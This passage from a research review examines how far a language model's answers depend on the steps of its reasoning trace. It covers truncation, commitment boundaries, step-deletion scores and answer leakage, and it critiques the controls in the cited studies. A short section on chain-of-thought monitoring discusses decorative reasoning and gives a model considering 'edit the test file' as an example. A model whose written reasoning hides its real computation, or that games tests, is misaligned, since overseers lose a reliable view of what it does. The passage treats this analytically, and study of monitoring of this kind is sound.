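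More than half of the possible gain thus disappears when traces of the same question must share a limit. Some of that loss is real, because different traces reach the answer at different points. But some of the gain from separate limits may have been luck, since each was chosen using only 16 answers, while the shared limit is chosen using 256. To separate the two effects, one could find the best cut using eight of the 16 answers and measure accuracy there with the other eight.

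### The commitment boundary

Measuring accuracy at every cut also can't show when a model settles on a wrong answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* by comparing each forced answer with the model's answer after its full trace, whether or not that answer is correct. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and the ZebraLogic logic puzzles.

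They forced an answer after every sentence and let the model write at most 64 tokens. This leaves much less room to complete the working than the 4,096 tokens in the previous experiment. As a measure of confidence, they took the probability of the answer's first token. If p(i) is the confidence after sentence i, that sentence's contribution is

Δ(i) = p(i) − p(i − 1)

and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δ(i).

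Across 3,119 gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500, the largest jump in confidence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was mostly near either its level without a trace or its level after the full trace. Scalena and colleagues infer that the answer usually emerges in one sentence rather than gradually. The 4.6 figure covers only this model and problem set.

Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace for which the model could already answer correctly without thinking, as well as traces that raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The remaining traces therefore had to contain a substantial rise in confidence, though it could have come in small stages. Their results provide little evidence about questions on which the entire trace was unnecessary, or about traces that ended with the model still unsure.

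A third filter removed traces in which different answers began with the same token. In one of Qwen's traces, the final answer was 49 and earlier candidates included 406 and 420. All three start with the token "4", so a high probability for that token could have corresponded to any of them. Such collisions affected about 9% of traces overall but 56.67% of Gemma's on AIME 2025, so Gemma's result on that set is based on fewer than half of its traces.

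The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma often crossed it after only 13% to 23% of its tokens, while gpt-oss-20b crossed it after 43% to 68%. So up to 87% of a trace could come after the model had settled on its answer. In every trace, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels.

Before the boundary, forced answers often changed. In some of gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, the model was temporarily confident of an answer other than its final one. These traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. On repeated attempts at the same problem, the model tended to consider the same wrong answers. The median overlap between two traces' sets of temporary answers was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is decent evidence that the early text tracks real changes in what the model would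 answer, rather than only looking like deliberation.

### Are the later steps inert?

Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the process without influencing it. Many of these steps sound like doubt. Sentences that open with "wait" or "but" were common both before and after the boundary, even though the forced answer no longer changed after it.

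To test the idea, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 by adding or subtracting up to 5, then forced an answer. In one condition, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they removed everything after the boundary and altered numbers in the prefix. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same and adds two conditions that would complete the comparison.

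| Text up to the boundary | Text after the boundary | Answer unchanged, 20% of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, 50% of numbers altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Removed | 61% | 27% |
| Intact | Altered | 95% | 72% |
| Altered | Intact | Not reported | Not reported |
| Removed | Altered | Not reported | Not reported |

Altering the prefix clearly did more damage. But in the second condition, altering half of the numbers in the later steps changed 28% of the answers, even though the prefix was intact and was enough by itself to produce the original answer. The model must therefore have used the later steps as well.

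This doesn't mean that the original tail was helping, because a false statement can mislead a model that would have answered correctly with no statement at all. In the hall trace from the opening section, cutting everything after sentence 4 should leave the answer at 400. If the tail is kept but sentence 8 is changed to "480 − 80 = 403", the model may well answer 403. The check was unnecessary, but its contents could still change the answer.

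The comparison between the two conditions is also unfair, because a model with an altered tail still has a clean prefix, while a model with an altered prefix has no other reasoning to use. The missing test is to alter the prefix and keep the original tail. In the bases problem from the previous section, the tail repeats the answer 70 several times, so a model given that tail might still answer 70 despite mistakes in the derivation. If the answer also stayed the same 95% of the time in this test, the same reasoning would suggest that the prefix doesn't affect the answer.

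A toy calculation shows how much a backup could matter. Suppose that after truncation the answer depends on two numbers in the prefix, and both have to be right. If each has an independent 20% chance of being altered, both are unaltered in 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of runs. If the chance is 50%, both are unaltered in 25% of runs. Now suppose the whole trace is present and the answer changes only if two numbers in the tail are both altered. With a 20% chance of altering each number, the answer stays the same in 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%, of runs. With a 50% chance, it stays the same in 75%.

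These four predictions are within 3 points of the measured results. Real traces contain many more numbers, and matching four results doesn't prove that the model works this way. But the match shows that the contrast could arise even if each condition depended on equally many numbers, as long as those numbers formed a chain in the prefix and a set of backups in the tail.

A like-for-like test would also have to control for how many numbers each part contains and how many of those numbers state the answer. The sentence at the boundary may well be the first to state the answer, and altering that sentence counts as damage to the prefix. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later tokens as useless. Their test concerns the answer a model gives when forced to answer, and they note that later steps might adjust the model's confidence or help it with follow-up questions.

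### Stopping a model while it writes

A deployed system has neither an answer key nor the rest of the trace, so it can't use most of the measures described so far to decide when to stop, even if they work well for analysis.

| Measure | Place it picks out | Uses the correct answer | Uses the finished trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct solution (Chen and colleagues) | The correct answer first appears in a solution | Yes | No |
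| First verified answer (Wei and colleagues) | A program can first extract the correct answer from a sentence prefix | Yes | No |
| Highest accuracy (Guan and colleagues) | Sampled answers are most often correct | Yes | Yes |
| Commitment boundary (Scalena and colleagues) | Confidence makes its largest jump | No | Yes |

Scalena and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations to detect their boundary during generation, so that reasoning could stop there. They claim savings of up to 55% of the trace with negligible loss, although the paper's conclusion gives 35%. The 55% is the median saving for Gemma on MATH-500 and the best result for Qwen on the other problem sets. The classifier missed the boundary entirely in 25% of Gemma's MATH-500 traces.

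Their detailed accuracy figures for gpt-oss-20b are more modest. On MATH-500, stopping at the first sign of commitment saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the full-trace accuracy. Waiting for five signs in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, the rule saved just 6% of tokens, yet accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, a loss that is hard to call negligible. Cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length still did worse on all four sets.

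Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, proposed a rule that needs no training. After each paragraph of the trace, software temporarily adds the marker that ends the thinking section and looks at the model's probabilities for the next token. It then calculates their entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if the model gives one token all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The software keeps a running estimate of how much the entropy has varied over recent paragraphs and ends the reasoning when this variation falls below a threshold, even if the entropy is still above zero.

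This takes little compute because the model never has to write out a trial answer. Wang and colleagues estimate that each check takes about as long as generating one extra token. They also show that a small model can do the checking for a larger one. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide when a 70-billion-parameter model should stop reasoning, and a local 4-billion-parameter model to do the same for Claude 3.7.

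To measure how much accuracy was lost by stopping early, Wang and colleagues sampled 128 answers after each paragraph. On some questions, accuracy levelled off within the first 10% to 20% of the token budget. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, their rule used 12% to 22% fewer tokens than giving every question the same limit, with no loss of accuracy. It performed about as well as a rule based on the model's confidence in a five-token trial answer, with about a fifth of the computation.

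The rule often saves nothing on questions that the model can't solve, because the entropy never settles and the model uses its entire budget. For GPQA-Diamond, Wang and colleagues report savings only on questions that the model answered correctly more than 80% of the time, and users can't identify those questions before the model has answered them. A user with many difficult questions would probably save less.

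Results for confidence-based stopping also vary between question sets. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with DEER, which ends the reasoning when the model is confident enough in a trial answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model derived from R1, DEER cut the average MATH-500 trace from 3,955 tokens to 2,143, while accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.8%. On AIME 2025, it halved the tokens and left accuracy unchanged at 36.7%. On a set of algebra questions, it cut tokens by 37%, but accuracy fell from 90.0% to 79.0%.

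All of these savings are well short of what would be possible with hindsight. Guan and colleagues estimate that choosing the best cut in every trace could match full-trace accuracy with only 14.2% of the tokens. They tested one published stopping method for each of the three types of restriction, and each fell below the hindsight ceiling for its type. This is partly because the ceilings include some luck, and partly because it's often clear only afterwards that the model had already done enough.

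### What a sufficient prefix leaves open

If a model gives the same answer from the first 40% of a trace as from the full trace, that 40% is sufficient for the answer, given the forcing phrase used and the number of tokens the model could still write. This is all an engineer needs to know to save tokens, but it doesn't show that all of the 40% was necessary.

Truncation can't show which segments the model needs, because it always keeps the beginning. Of the 128 possible combinations of segments in the bases trace, truncation tests only eight: nothing, the first segment, the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. The fourth segment gives the two bases. Truncation can't keep it without also keeping the setup, the remainder and the divisors, though the model might give the same answer without them.

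The same limitation affects the search for a single decisive sentence. Suppose the answer needs two facts, A and B, and neither helps the model on its own. If A comes first in the trace, confidence stays flat after A and jumps after B, so B gets all the credit. If B came first, A would get it all. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over every order, while a truncation curve uses only the order in which the model wrote them.

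A commitment boundary may therefore mark the last piece the model needed, after most of the work is done. In the hall trace, the jump might come at sentence 4, where the model multiplies 10 by 40, and sentence 3, which supplies the 10, would get little credit. The text before the boundary can also include failed approaches that the model dropped before it found the answer. Every prefix that reaches the boundary contains them, so truncation can't show whether the answer would have been the same without them.

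## Deleting steps from the middle: which ones the answer needs

Unlike truncation, deletion can test whether the answer needed a particular early step. Researchers usually split the trace into steps, score each step by how important it seems, and delete the lowest-scoring 10%, then 20%, and so on. After each deletion, the model answers from the remaining text. Plotting accuracy against the share of steps deleted gives a deletion curve.

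A curve that stays flat as many steps are deleted shows that the model can do without the steps the score selected, as long as the other steps remain. Any further conclusion depends on what the researchers compare the curve with.

### Reading a deletion curve

In *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) plot a curve with several useful comparisons. They score each step by summing the entropy of the model's probabilities for each token, so predictable steps score low.

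They tested a 7-billion-parameter model derived from R1 on 50 maths problems, splitting its traces into steps at blank lines and replacing each deleted step with a placeholder. With full traces, the model solved 74% of the problems. Accuracy held until more than 80% of the steps were gone when they deleted the lowest-entropy steps first, but began to fall at about 40% when they deleted steps at random. When they deleted the highest-entropy steps first, accuracy fell immediately, and beyond 40% the model did worse than with no trace.

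Random deletion shows whether the score picks steps better than chance, and deleting the highest-scoring steps first shows whether high scores mark steps that matter. The accuracy with no trace shows where the curve should end once every step is deleted. Here it also shows that accuracy can be lower with a damaged trace than with none, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the model needed the deleted steps, because the remaining text may have caused the errors.

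The advantage over random deletion looks smaller if we count tokens. Li, Zhong and colleagues report that the lowest-entropy 80% of steps contain only about 40% of the tokens, so the deleted steps were about half the average length. Deleting 40% of steps at random also removes about 40% of the tokens, and the random curve began to fall at that point. The two curves may therefore start falling at about the same share of tokens removed. A fair random control would match the amount of text removed rather than the number of steps.

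Li, Zhong and colleagues conclude that marking each gap with a placeholder is critical at high deletion rates. They base this on accuracy at 90% deletion, which was 70% with their placeholder and 68% without one, a difference of one problem out of 50.

Another control is to hide the answer wherever the trace states it. In the bases problem, the answer, 70, appears seven times. If a score ranks those lines highly, pruning will keep at least one of them while deleting everything else, and the curve will stay flat even if the model only copies the answer.

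The measured effect of cutting also depends on whether the researchers include traces that ended in a wrong answer. If they keep only correct traces, accuracy starts at 100% and can't rise. The curve then leaves out any wrong answers that a cut would have corrected, so it overstates the net loss of accuracy. Li, Zhong and colleagues' 50 problems include the 13 that the model got wrong with its full trace.

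### The True-Thinking Score

Entropy measures how predictable a step was when the model wrote it. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025, revised 2026), Zhao, Sun and colleagues instead try to measure how much a step affects the answer. They call steps with a real effect "true thinking" and steps with almost none "decorative thinking".

They treat each sentence as a step. To score a step, they discard everything after it and force an answer with the words "The final result is". They do this four times, once for each combination of original or altered step and original or altered preceding text. To alter a passage, they add a random nonzero integer between −3 and 3 to the numbers in it.

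Write y\* for the answer the model gives after its full trace, whether or not it is correct. The True-Thinking Score combines two effects:

necessity effect = P(y\* | original context, original step) − P(y\* | original context, altered step)

sufficiency effect = P(y\* | altered context, original step) − P(y\* | altered context, altered step)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

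The table applies this to the hall trace from the opening section, in which the answer is 400. All the probabilities are invented.

| Step | Original context, original step | Original context, altered step | Altered context, original step | Altered context, altered step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 4, "10 × 40 = 400 seats" | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Sentence 8, "480 − 80 = 400, the same as before" | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
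| A step too early to help yet | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A step the model doesn't need | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

For sentence 4, the necessity effect is 0.98 − 0.38 = 0.60, and the sufficiency effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The score is their average, 0.65.

Sentence 8, the check, shows why the score uses two contexts. In the original context, altering the check changes almost nothing, because sentence 4 already gives the answer. When sentence 4 contains a wrong number, the check can supply the right one, and its effect rises to 0.50. In real traces, Zhao and colleagues often found large differences between the two effects for the same step.

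Because the formula uses absolute values, a step that pulls the model away from its final answer scores as high as one that supports it. This makes sense for measuring influence but is awkward for pruning, since misleading steps with high scores are kept.

### Most steps score close to zero

Zhao and colleagues applied the score to eleven models with between 1.5 billion and about 1 trillion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they counted the steps that scored 0.005 or less, meaning the two effects averaged at most half a percentage point. These steps made up nearly 60% of the trace for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. A program that sorted steps by keywords and mathematical symbols classified most of these low-scoring steps as intermediate calculations.

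In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model derived from R1, the average score of a step on AIME problems was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. High- and low-scoring steps alternated throughout the traces, although later steps tended to score higher.

To test whether the model needed the low-scoring steps, Zhao and colleagues deleted steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces on MATH and gave the rest back to the model. Accuracy mostly held when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and dropped a little when they deleted the lowest-scoring 70%. It fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps first. At a given length, the pruned traces also gave better accuracy than traces shortened by asking the model to be concise or by using a separate model to remove unimportant words.

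The paper doesn't describe a random control or any attempt to hide the answer. A sentence that states the answer just before the model has to give it should score highly, so deleting the highest-scoring sentences first would tend to remove it, while deleting the lowest-scoring first would keep it. This alone may explain some of the gap between the two curves.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 MATH traces from which they had deleted half the steps. On new MATH problems, accuracy stayed at 88% while the average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488. They describe this as a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third. They seem to have reported the share that was left. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, traces became 20% shorter.

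Nemotron's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 87%, a surprisingly large gain from a method for saving tokens. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 94% on GSM8K in Li, Zhong and colleagues' tests, so Nemotron may have lost points for something other than its reasoning, such as the format of its answers. Zhao and colleagues didn't report results for a model trained on the same 300 traces with nothing deleted, which would have shown how much of the gain came from pruning.

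### Two ways to score zero

The last two rows of the invented table show why a score of zero is hard to interpret. In one, the model can't reach the answer yet, with or without the step, but the step could still be essential. In the other, the model can reach the answer whatever the trace contains, so the step might fairly be called "decorative".

Steps of the first kind get low scores because the test never uses the text after them. Segments A and B from the earlier section illustrate this if we assume that A comes first and that altering a segment is as bad as removing it.

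| Measure | Either segment is enough | The answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| True-Thinking Score of A | 1 | 0 |
| True-Thinking Score of B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Accuracy lost by deleting A only | 0 | 1 |

The score for the first segment, A, is the reverse of what a pruner needs. When the answer needs both segments, A has no effect by itself, so it scores 0 and is pruned first, even though deleting it makes the answer wrong. When either segment is enough, A scores 1, even though deleting it leaves the answer correct.

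Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* that scores that use only the prefix may undervalue preparatory steps. This could help explain why later steps tended to score higher in Zhao and colleagues' traces.

The pruned traces did much better than the example would predict, probably because later steps repeat the results of earlier ones. Their success therefore doesn't show that the model could have written the remaining text without the deleted steps.

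When a sentence has no numbers to alter, Zhao and colleagues drop it instead, so their ranking mixes two treatments. A false statement left by an altered calculation is likely to do more damage than the gap left by a dropped plan. A plan in words could therefore score lower than an equally important calculation.

The procedure alters only the numbers in the preceding context, which seems to have affected one of the paper's examples of a decorative check. Nemotron3-Nano had simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result. Altering the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in 100 billion, whether or not the preceding context was altered. But the text before the check ends with "cot x", which contains no numbers, so the procedure left the answer in place and the model could read it in all four conditions.

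Some checks did score near zero when the preceding answer was a number. In a problem about an octagon, the model calculated a side length of 4.14 inches, then recalculated it with more decimal places and got 4.14 again. Every checking step scored below 0.005. This is better evidence that the model did not use the check, though it could also have recomputed the answer from the question.

For multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite each step with a subtle error, such as changing "bookstores" to "train stations". Rewriting could also replace dropping steps in maths problems, which would treat every step the same way. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as approximate and acknowledge that it may miss some of the ways steps affect an answer.

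### Making a model use a step it had ignored

If the score measures something real about how a model treats a step, it should leave a trace inside the model. Zhao and colleagues looked for one in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. At a given layer, they averaged the activations for steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. The difference is a direction that they can add to or subtract from any step's activations while the model runs.

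In the engagement test, the model had answered correctly despite an altered step, and the researchers added the direction to see whether the model would now answer incorrectly. In the disengagement test, an altered step had misled the model, and they subtracted the direction to see whether the model would recover. The table shows how often the answer flipped on MATH, using the most effective layer. The direction came from a different set of competition problems, and the random direction had the same size as the tested direction.

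| Model | Engagement, score-based direction | Engagement, random direction | Disengagement, score-based direction | Disengagement, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-derived Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-derived Llama, 8 billion parameters | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron, 1.5 billion parameters | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

The Qwen results are strong, but for Llama the direction was only 6.3 points better than a random one at helping the model recover. Random directions corrected many errors in this test, perhaps because any disturbance can help a model recover from a mistake.

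Adding the direction almost tripled the model's attention to the step, which fits Zhao and colleagues' view that the direction makes the model use the step. However, they count any wrong answer as a success in the engagement test. If the altered step reads "10 × 40 = 402", an answer of 402 would suggest that the model followed it, while an answer of 17 would suggest that the intervention had damaged the model. Counting these two kinds of wrong answer separately would make the result more convincing.

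They also collected cases in which the model ignored a correct check and followed an earlier error they had inserted. Adding the direction to the check fixed up to about 51% of these answers. This suggests at least some checks contained information the model could have used but didn't.

### Do low scores make traces untrustworthy?

Zhao and colleagues infer from the large number of low-scoring steps that people who read traces to look for misbehaviour may get a misleading view of the model's computation. But their score measures whether the text of a step influences the answer, and those readers need to know whether the text reveals what the model is doing. A step can do this without influencing the answer. Suppose a model works out 400 within its layers and then writes "10 × 40 = 400". Altering that sentence may not change the answer, because the model can do the calculation again, but the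 original sentence is still an accurate report.

How much a low score means also depends on the type of problem. A model as large as Kimi-K2.6 may be able to solve many MATH problems without written reasoning, so a low score on those is weak evidence about harder tasks, where the computation has to pass through the text. And if a model writes "I could edit the test file instead", monitoring is concerned with what the model does next, which a forced answer to a maths problem doesn't measure.

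The results do support a narrower warning that a written check isn't enough to show that a model has tested its answer. In the cases Zhao and colleagues collected, the check disagreed with the inserted error, but the model followed the error anyway.

### Cheaper ways to score a step

The True-Thinking Score requires four forced answers for every step, so scoring a trace with hundreds of steps takes a lot of compute. Several other scores take less because they use information the model already produces or need fewer runs.

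Step entropy costs almost nothing, because the model calculates the probabilities as it writes. Li, Zhong and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for it. Write S for a step and A for the answer. They prove that

I(S; A | all other steps) ≤ H(S | earlier steps)

The left side is the information the step adds about the answer for someone who already has every other step, and the right side is the step's entropy. The bound holds because a step can't provide more information than there was uncertainty about it, and knowing the later steps as well can't increase that uncertainty. It also holds for a set of steps if we add up their entropies.

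The proof is correct, but information in this sense doesn't measure the work of calculating. If a model writes "400" with near certainty after "10 × 40 =", it can probably produce 400 again when that one line is missing. But if a trace has 20 such lines, each easy to predict from the one before, their entropies still add up to almost nothing, and a model that loses all 20 would have to do the whole calculation at once. If the trace is working memory, the predictable steps can be the ones the model needs to write down, so experiments are needed to justify deleting them.

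Li, Zhong and colleagues deleted the lowest-entropy 80% of steps from reasoning traces on four sets of maths problems. For QwQ-32B, they also measured accuracy with no trace, so we can work out how much of the trace's benefit remained after the deletion.

| Problems | Full trace | 80% of steps deleted | No trace | Share of benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.09% | 93.56% | 93.86% | Almost no benefit to keep |
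| MATH-500 | 92.35% | 91.75% | 88.53% | 84% |
| AIME 2024 | 79.13% | 74.07% | 62.07% | 70% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.67% | 65.52% | 56.67% | 89% |

The GSM8K results don't show which steps matter, because QwQ does just as well without any steps. The AIME results are more informative but very noisy, since each year's set has only 30 questions. Two smaller R1-derived models each lost about 7 points on AIME 2024, which is a difference of two questions.

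Li, Zhong and colleagues also report that pruning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.31% to 81.48%. Neither figure is a possible score on the test's 30 questions. They match 23 correct out of 29 and 22 out of 27, so the apparent improvement may come from leaving out some questions. Their most reliable results are for two large collections of problems, where accuracy fell from 63.74% to 62.17% on about 40,000 problems and from 48.39% to 47.31% on about 90,000. Deleting these steps therefore seems to cause a small but real loss of accuracy.

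Steps can also be scored by the attention they receive. *ATTNPO* adds up the attention each step receives from the solution that the model writes after its trace, then divides by the number of tokens in the step. Without that division, long steps could get high scores just for being long, a bias that *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) describes in R1-derived models. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) instead measures how much later steps attend to an earlier one.

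A model has many attention heads, small units that each direct attention in their own way. To find the heads that attend more to essential steps than to redundant ones, *ATTNPO* had three language models label the steps in traces for 300 fairly easy questions and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. In pairs of one essential and one redundant step, the best head gave more attention to the essential step 95% of the time in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter one. Most heads did no better than chance.

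Those percentages measure agreement with other models' judgments on easy questions, which were chosen because the labels would be clearer. The researchers then deleted steps from AIME 2024 traces that had reached correct answers. Removing the 30% of steps with the least attention had little effect, while removing the 30% with the most attention hurt performance. But the model could write a new step-by-step solution after each deletion, so it could have redone the missing work.

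They also used a lenient measure, which counts a question as solved if at least one of 32 attempts is correct. Even if the success rate of each attempt fell from 90% to 20%, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts would still be above 99.9%. Removing low-attention steps had a small effect on this measure, but it could have substantially reduced the accuracy of single attempts.

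Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMOPro*, measure how much less likely the known correct answer becomes when one step is missing. Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a model finds a text, and it is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. Their score, called PIR, is

PIR = log(perplexity of the answer without the step ÷ perplexity of the answer with the step)

If the answer is a single token whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 when the step is removed, its perplexity doubles, and the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the answer becomes more likely without the step, the score is negative. This makes PIR better than the True-Thinking Score at picking out misleading steps. However, the later steps stay in place, so a step whose result is repeated later can score near zero.

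Xiao and colleagues applied the score to only part of each trace. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet divide each trace into steps and help sort them into four types. They then allowed checks, alternative methods and error corrections to be deleted, but kept every step that moved the solution forward. These protected steps made up 60% to 71% of the tokens in their three datasets, and the experiment didn't test whether the answer needed them.

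PIR also measures how much a step matters to a model other than the one that generated it. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Gemini, but Xiao and colleagues calculated the perplexities with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They then tested the pruned traces by fine-tuning models on them. These models were 0.9 to 6.6 points more accurate than models trained on the full traces and used 3% to 41% fewer tokens. This makes PIR a promising way to choose training text, but it provides much weaker evidence about which steps the original answers depended on.

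The table compares the controls in the four experiments that deleted steps and then measured accuracy directly.

| Experiment | Random deletion | Deletion from the top | Stated answer hidden | Wrong traces included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-Thinking Score (Zhao and colleagues) | Not described | Yes | Not described | Not stated |
| Step entropy (Li, Zhong and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Not described | Yes |
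| Attention (*ATTNPO*) | Not described | Yes | Not described | No |
| Comparison of scores (Li, Bai and colleagues) | Not described | Not described | Yes | No |

The last of these is the only direct comparison of the scores that take less compute. Li, Bai and colleagues took 50 correct traces from the 7-billion-parameter R1-derived model, hid the step that gave the final answer, and deleted the steps that scored lowest on attention, entropy or a score of their own, which comes from training the model not to write a given step. Their own score generally preserved accuracy best, especially at high deletion rates. Because every trace was correct, the comparison can't show which score best identifies the steps that lead a model to a wrong answer.

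## Reading off an answer compared with working it out

A model can stay accurate after heavy pruning because the remaining text may still contain the answer, which the model only has to copy, or because the model may solve the problem again. In either case, its accuracy doesn't show that the deleted text contributed nothing when the model first worked out the answer.

Chen, Liao and colleagues, who published the bases trace, ran experiments that help separate these explanations. They collected traces from OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 on AIME 2025 (30 problems, with ten traces each), CodeElo's programming tasks, and GPQA-Diamond. They damaged the traces by removing text, masking it with black squares, shuffling it, or adding false answers as noise, then gave each model its own damaged traces back.

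### Solving the problem again

The most extreme pruning removes the entire trace. The table compares the model's accuracy when it can write freely for up to 5,000 tokens before answering with its accuracy when it must answer without a trace (forced answering).

| Questions | Model | Full trace, forced answer | No trace, free writing | No trace, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | OLMo | 78.0% | 28.3% | 0.0% |
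| AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS | 91.3% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| AIME 2025 | DeepSeek | 88.7% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| CodeElo | OLMo | 55.9% | 49.0% | 7.6% |
| CodeElo | GPT-OSS | 50.2% | 23.2% | 21.8% |
| CodeElo | DeepSeek | 63.5% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | OLMo | 58.1% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS | 71.2% | 48.5% | 44.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | DeepSeek | 78.8% | 67.2% | 47.0% |

When OLMo could write freely, removing its whole trace lowered its code score by only about 6 points, so a researcher would learn very little by deleting a few steps under those conditions. The problem is easy to miss because the two modes scored within about a point of each other when traces were intact.

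Forced answering prevents most re-solving on AIME, but it works less well elsewhere. On GPQA, the models beat guessing even with no trace. On CodeElo, the forcing phrase only opens a program, so the model can still work out a solution while writing the code. DeepSeek's zero on code is also suspicious, because its score rose to 17.9% when random tokens replaced the trace. Random tokens contain no solution, so the zero may have come from a problem with the prompt's format.

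Even on AIME, a forced answer can involve some calculation. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) points out that the model can use its internal results for all the text it has kept, and that it runs through its layers a few more times before the answer appears.

A model that answers correctly from a bad trace may also be repairing the trace instead of solving the problem from scratch. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this by hiding the question and leaving only a corrupted trace. Models, especially larger ones, still sometimes gave the right answer, which is some evidence of repair. But traces often restate the question, as the bases trace does in its first line. If the corrupted traces did too, the models could still have solved the problem from scratch.

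### When the answer is still in the text

*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) calls the first point where a trace explicitly reveals the correct final answer "answer leakage". On AIME, where every answer is a whole number, it searches the text for the correct answer as a standalone number. This simple rule can also match the same number in an unrelated calculation.

To see how much leakage matters, Chen, Liao and colleagues masked every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS's AIME traces. Accuracy under forced answering fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. Some of the 18-point loss may come from damage to the working, since the same number can appear there too. The model didn't necessarily redo whole solutions to reach 73.3%, since a trace may leave only one addition to do, as the bases trace does.

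Leakage also changes how useful the rest of the trace appears. Removing every letter lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy by 1.3 points, to 90.0%, when the answer stayed in the text, and by 32.6 points when the answer was removed as well.

Chen, Liao and colleagues conclude that the prose is redundant, but their masking results suggest that other content can often substitute for the words. The table shows GPT-OSS's accuracy on AIME with and without letters when other content is also missing.

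| Also missing | Letters intact | Letters masked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 96.0% |
| Stated answer | 73.3% | 68.1% |
| Question | 89.3% | 92.8% |
| Question and stated answer | 63.7% | 18.8% |
| Question, stated answer and line order | 65.7% | 3.6% |

When the stated answer is missing, masking the letters lowers the score by about 5 points if the question is available and about 45 if it isn't. The words in the trace and the words in the question can apparently replace each other.

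The rise to 96.0% is probably not a real improvement. The paper calculates accuracy over successful runs only, and all eight of its results with masked letters fit a total of 276 runs instead of 300. One of them, 3.62%, can't come from more than 276 of the 300 runs. On that total, 96.0% is 265 correct answers, which would be 88.3% if the 24 missing runs were counted as wrong. Replacing every letter with a square may have made some long traces too long to process, and long traces tend to come from hard problems. The results with letters removed all fit 300 runs, so they are more reliable.

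A finer pruning method also keeps symbols over words. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) deleted tokens one at a time from solutions to school arithmetic problems. At each step, they removed the token whose deletion least reduced the joint probability of the remaining text and the answer. This removed pronouns and other referring words early and kept mathematical symbols longest. The pattern was weaker when they chose deletions using only the answer's probability, so some of the symbols may have survived because they made the rest of the trace more predictable.

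Leakage doesn't explain every case. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports that most of the benefit of the reasoning remained after researchers removed sentences that declared an answer, such as "therefore the answer is C". Words copied from the correct option didn't account for the benefit either, and the useful information seemed to be spread across the text. A passage can make one multiple-choice option much more likely without naming it, whereas an AIME answer is one of a thousand possible numbers.

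### Copying when the model could calculate

If a trace contains both the working and an answer, a model could use either. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tested which one three ordinary chat models with 1 to 2 billion parameters used. The study took school arithmetic problems that each model had already solved, edited the numbers in the model's written steps, and forced it to answer. The table shows how often the answer was still correct.

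| What the model could read | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Correct steps, wrong answer | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Wrong steps, correct answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |

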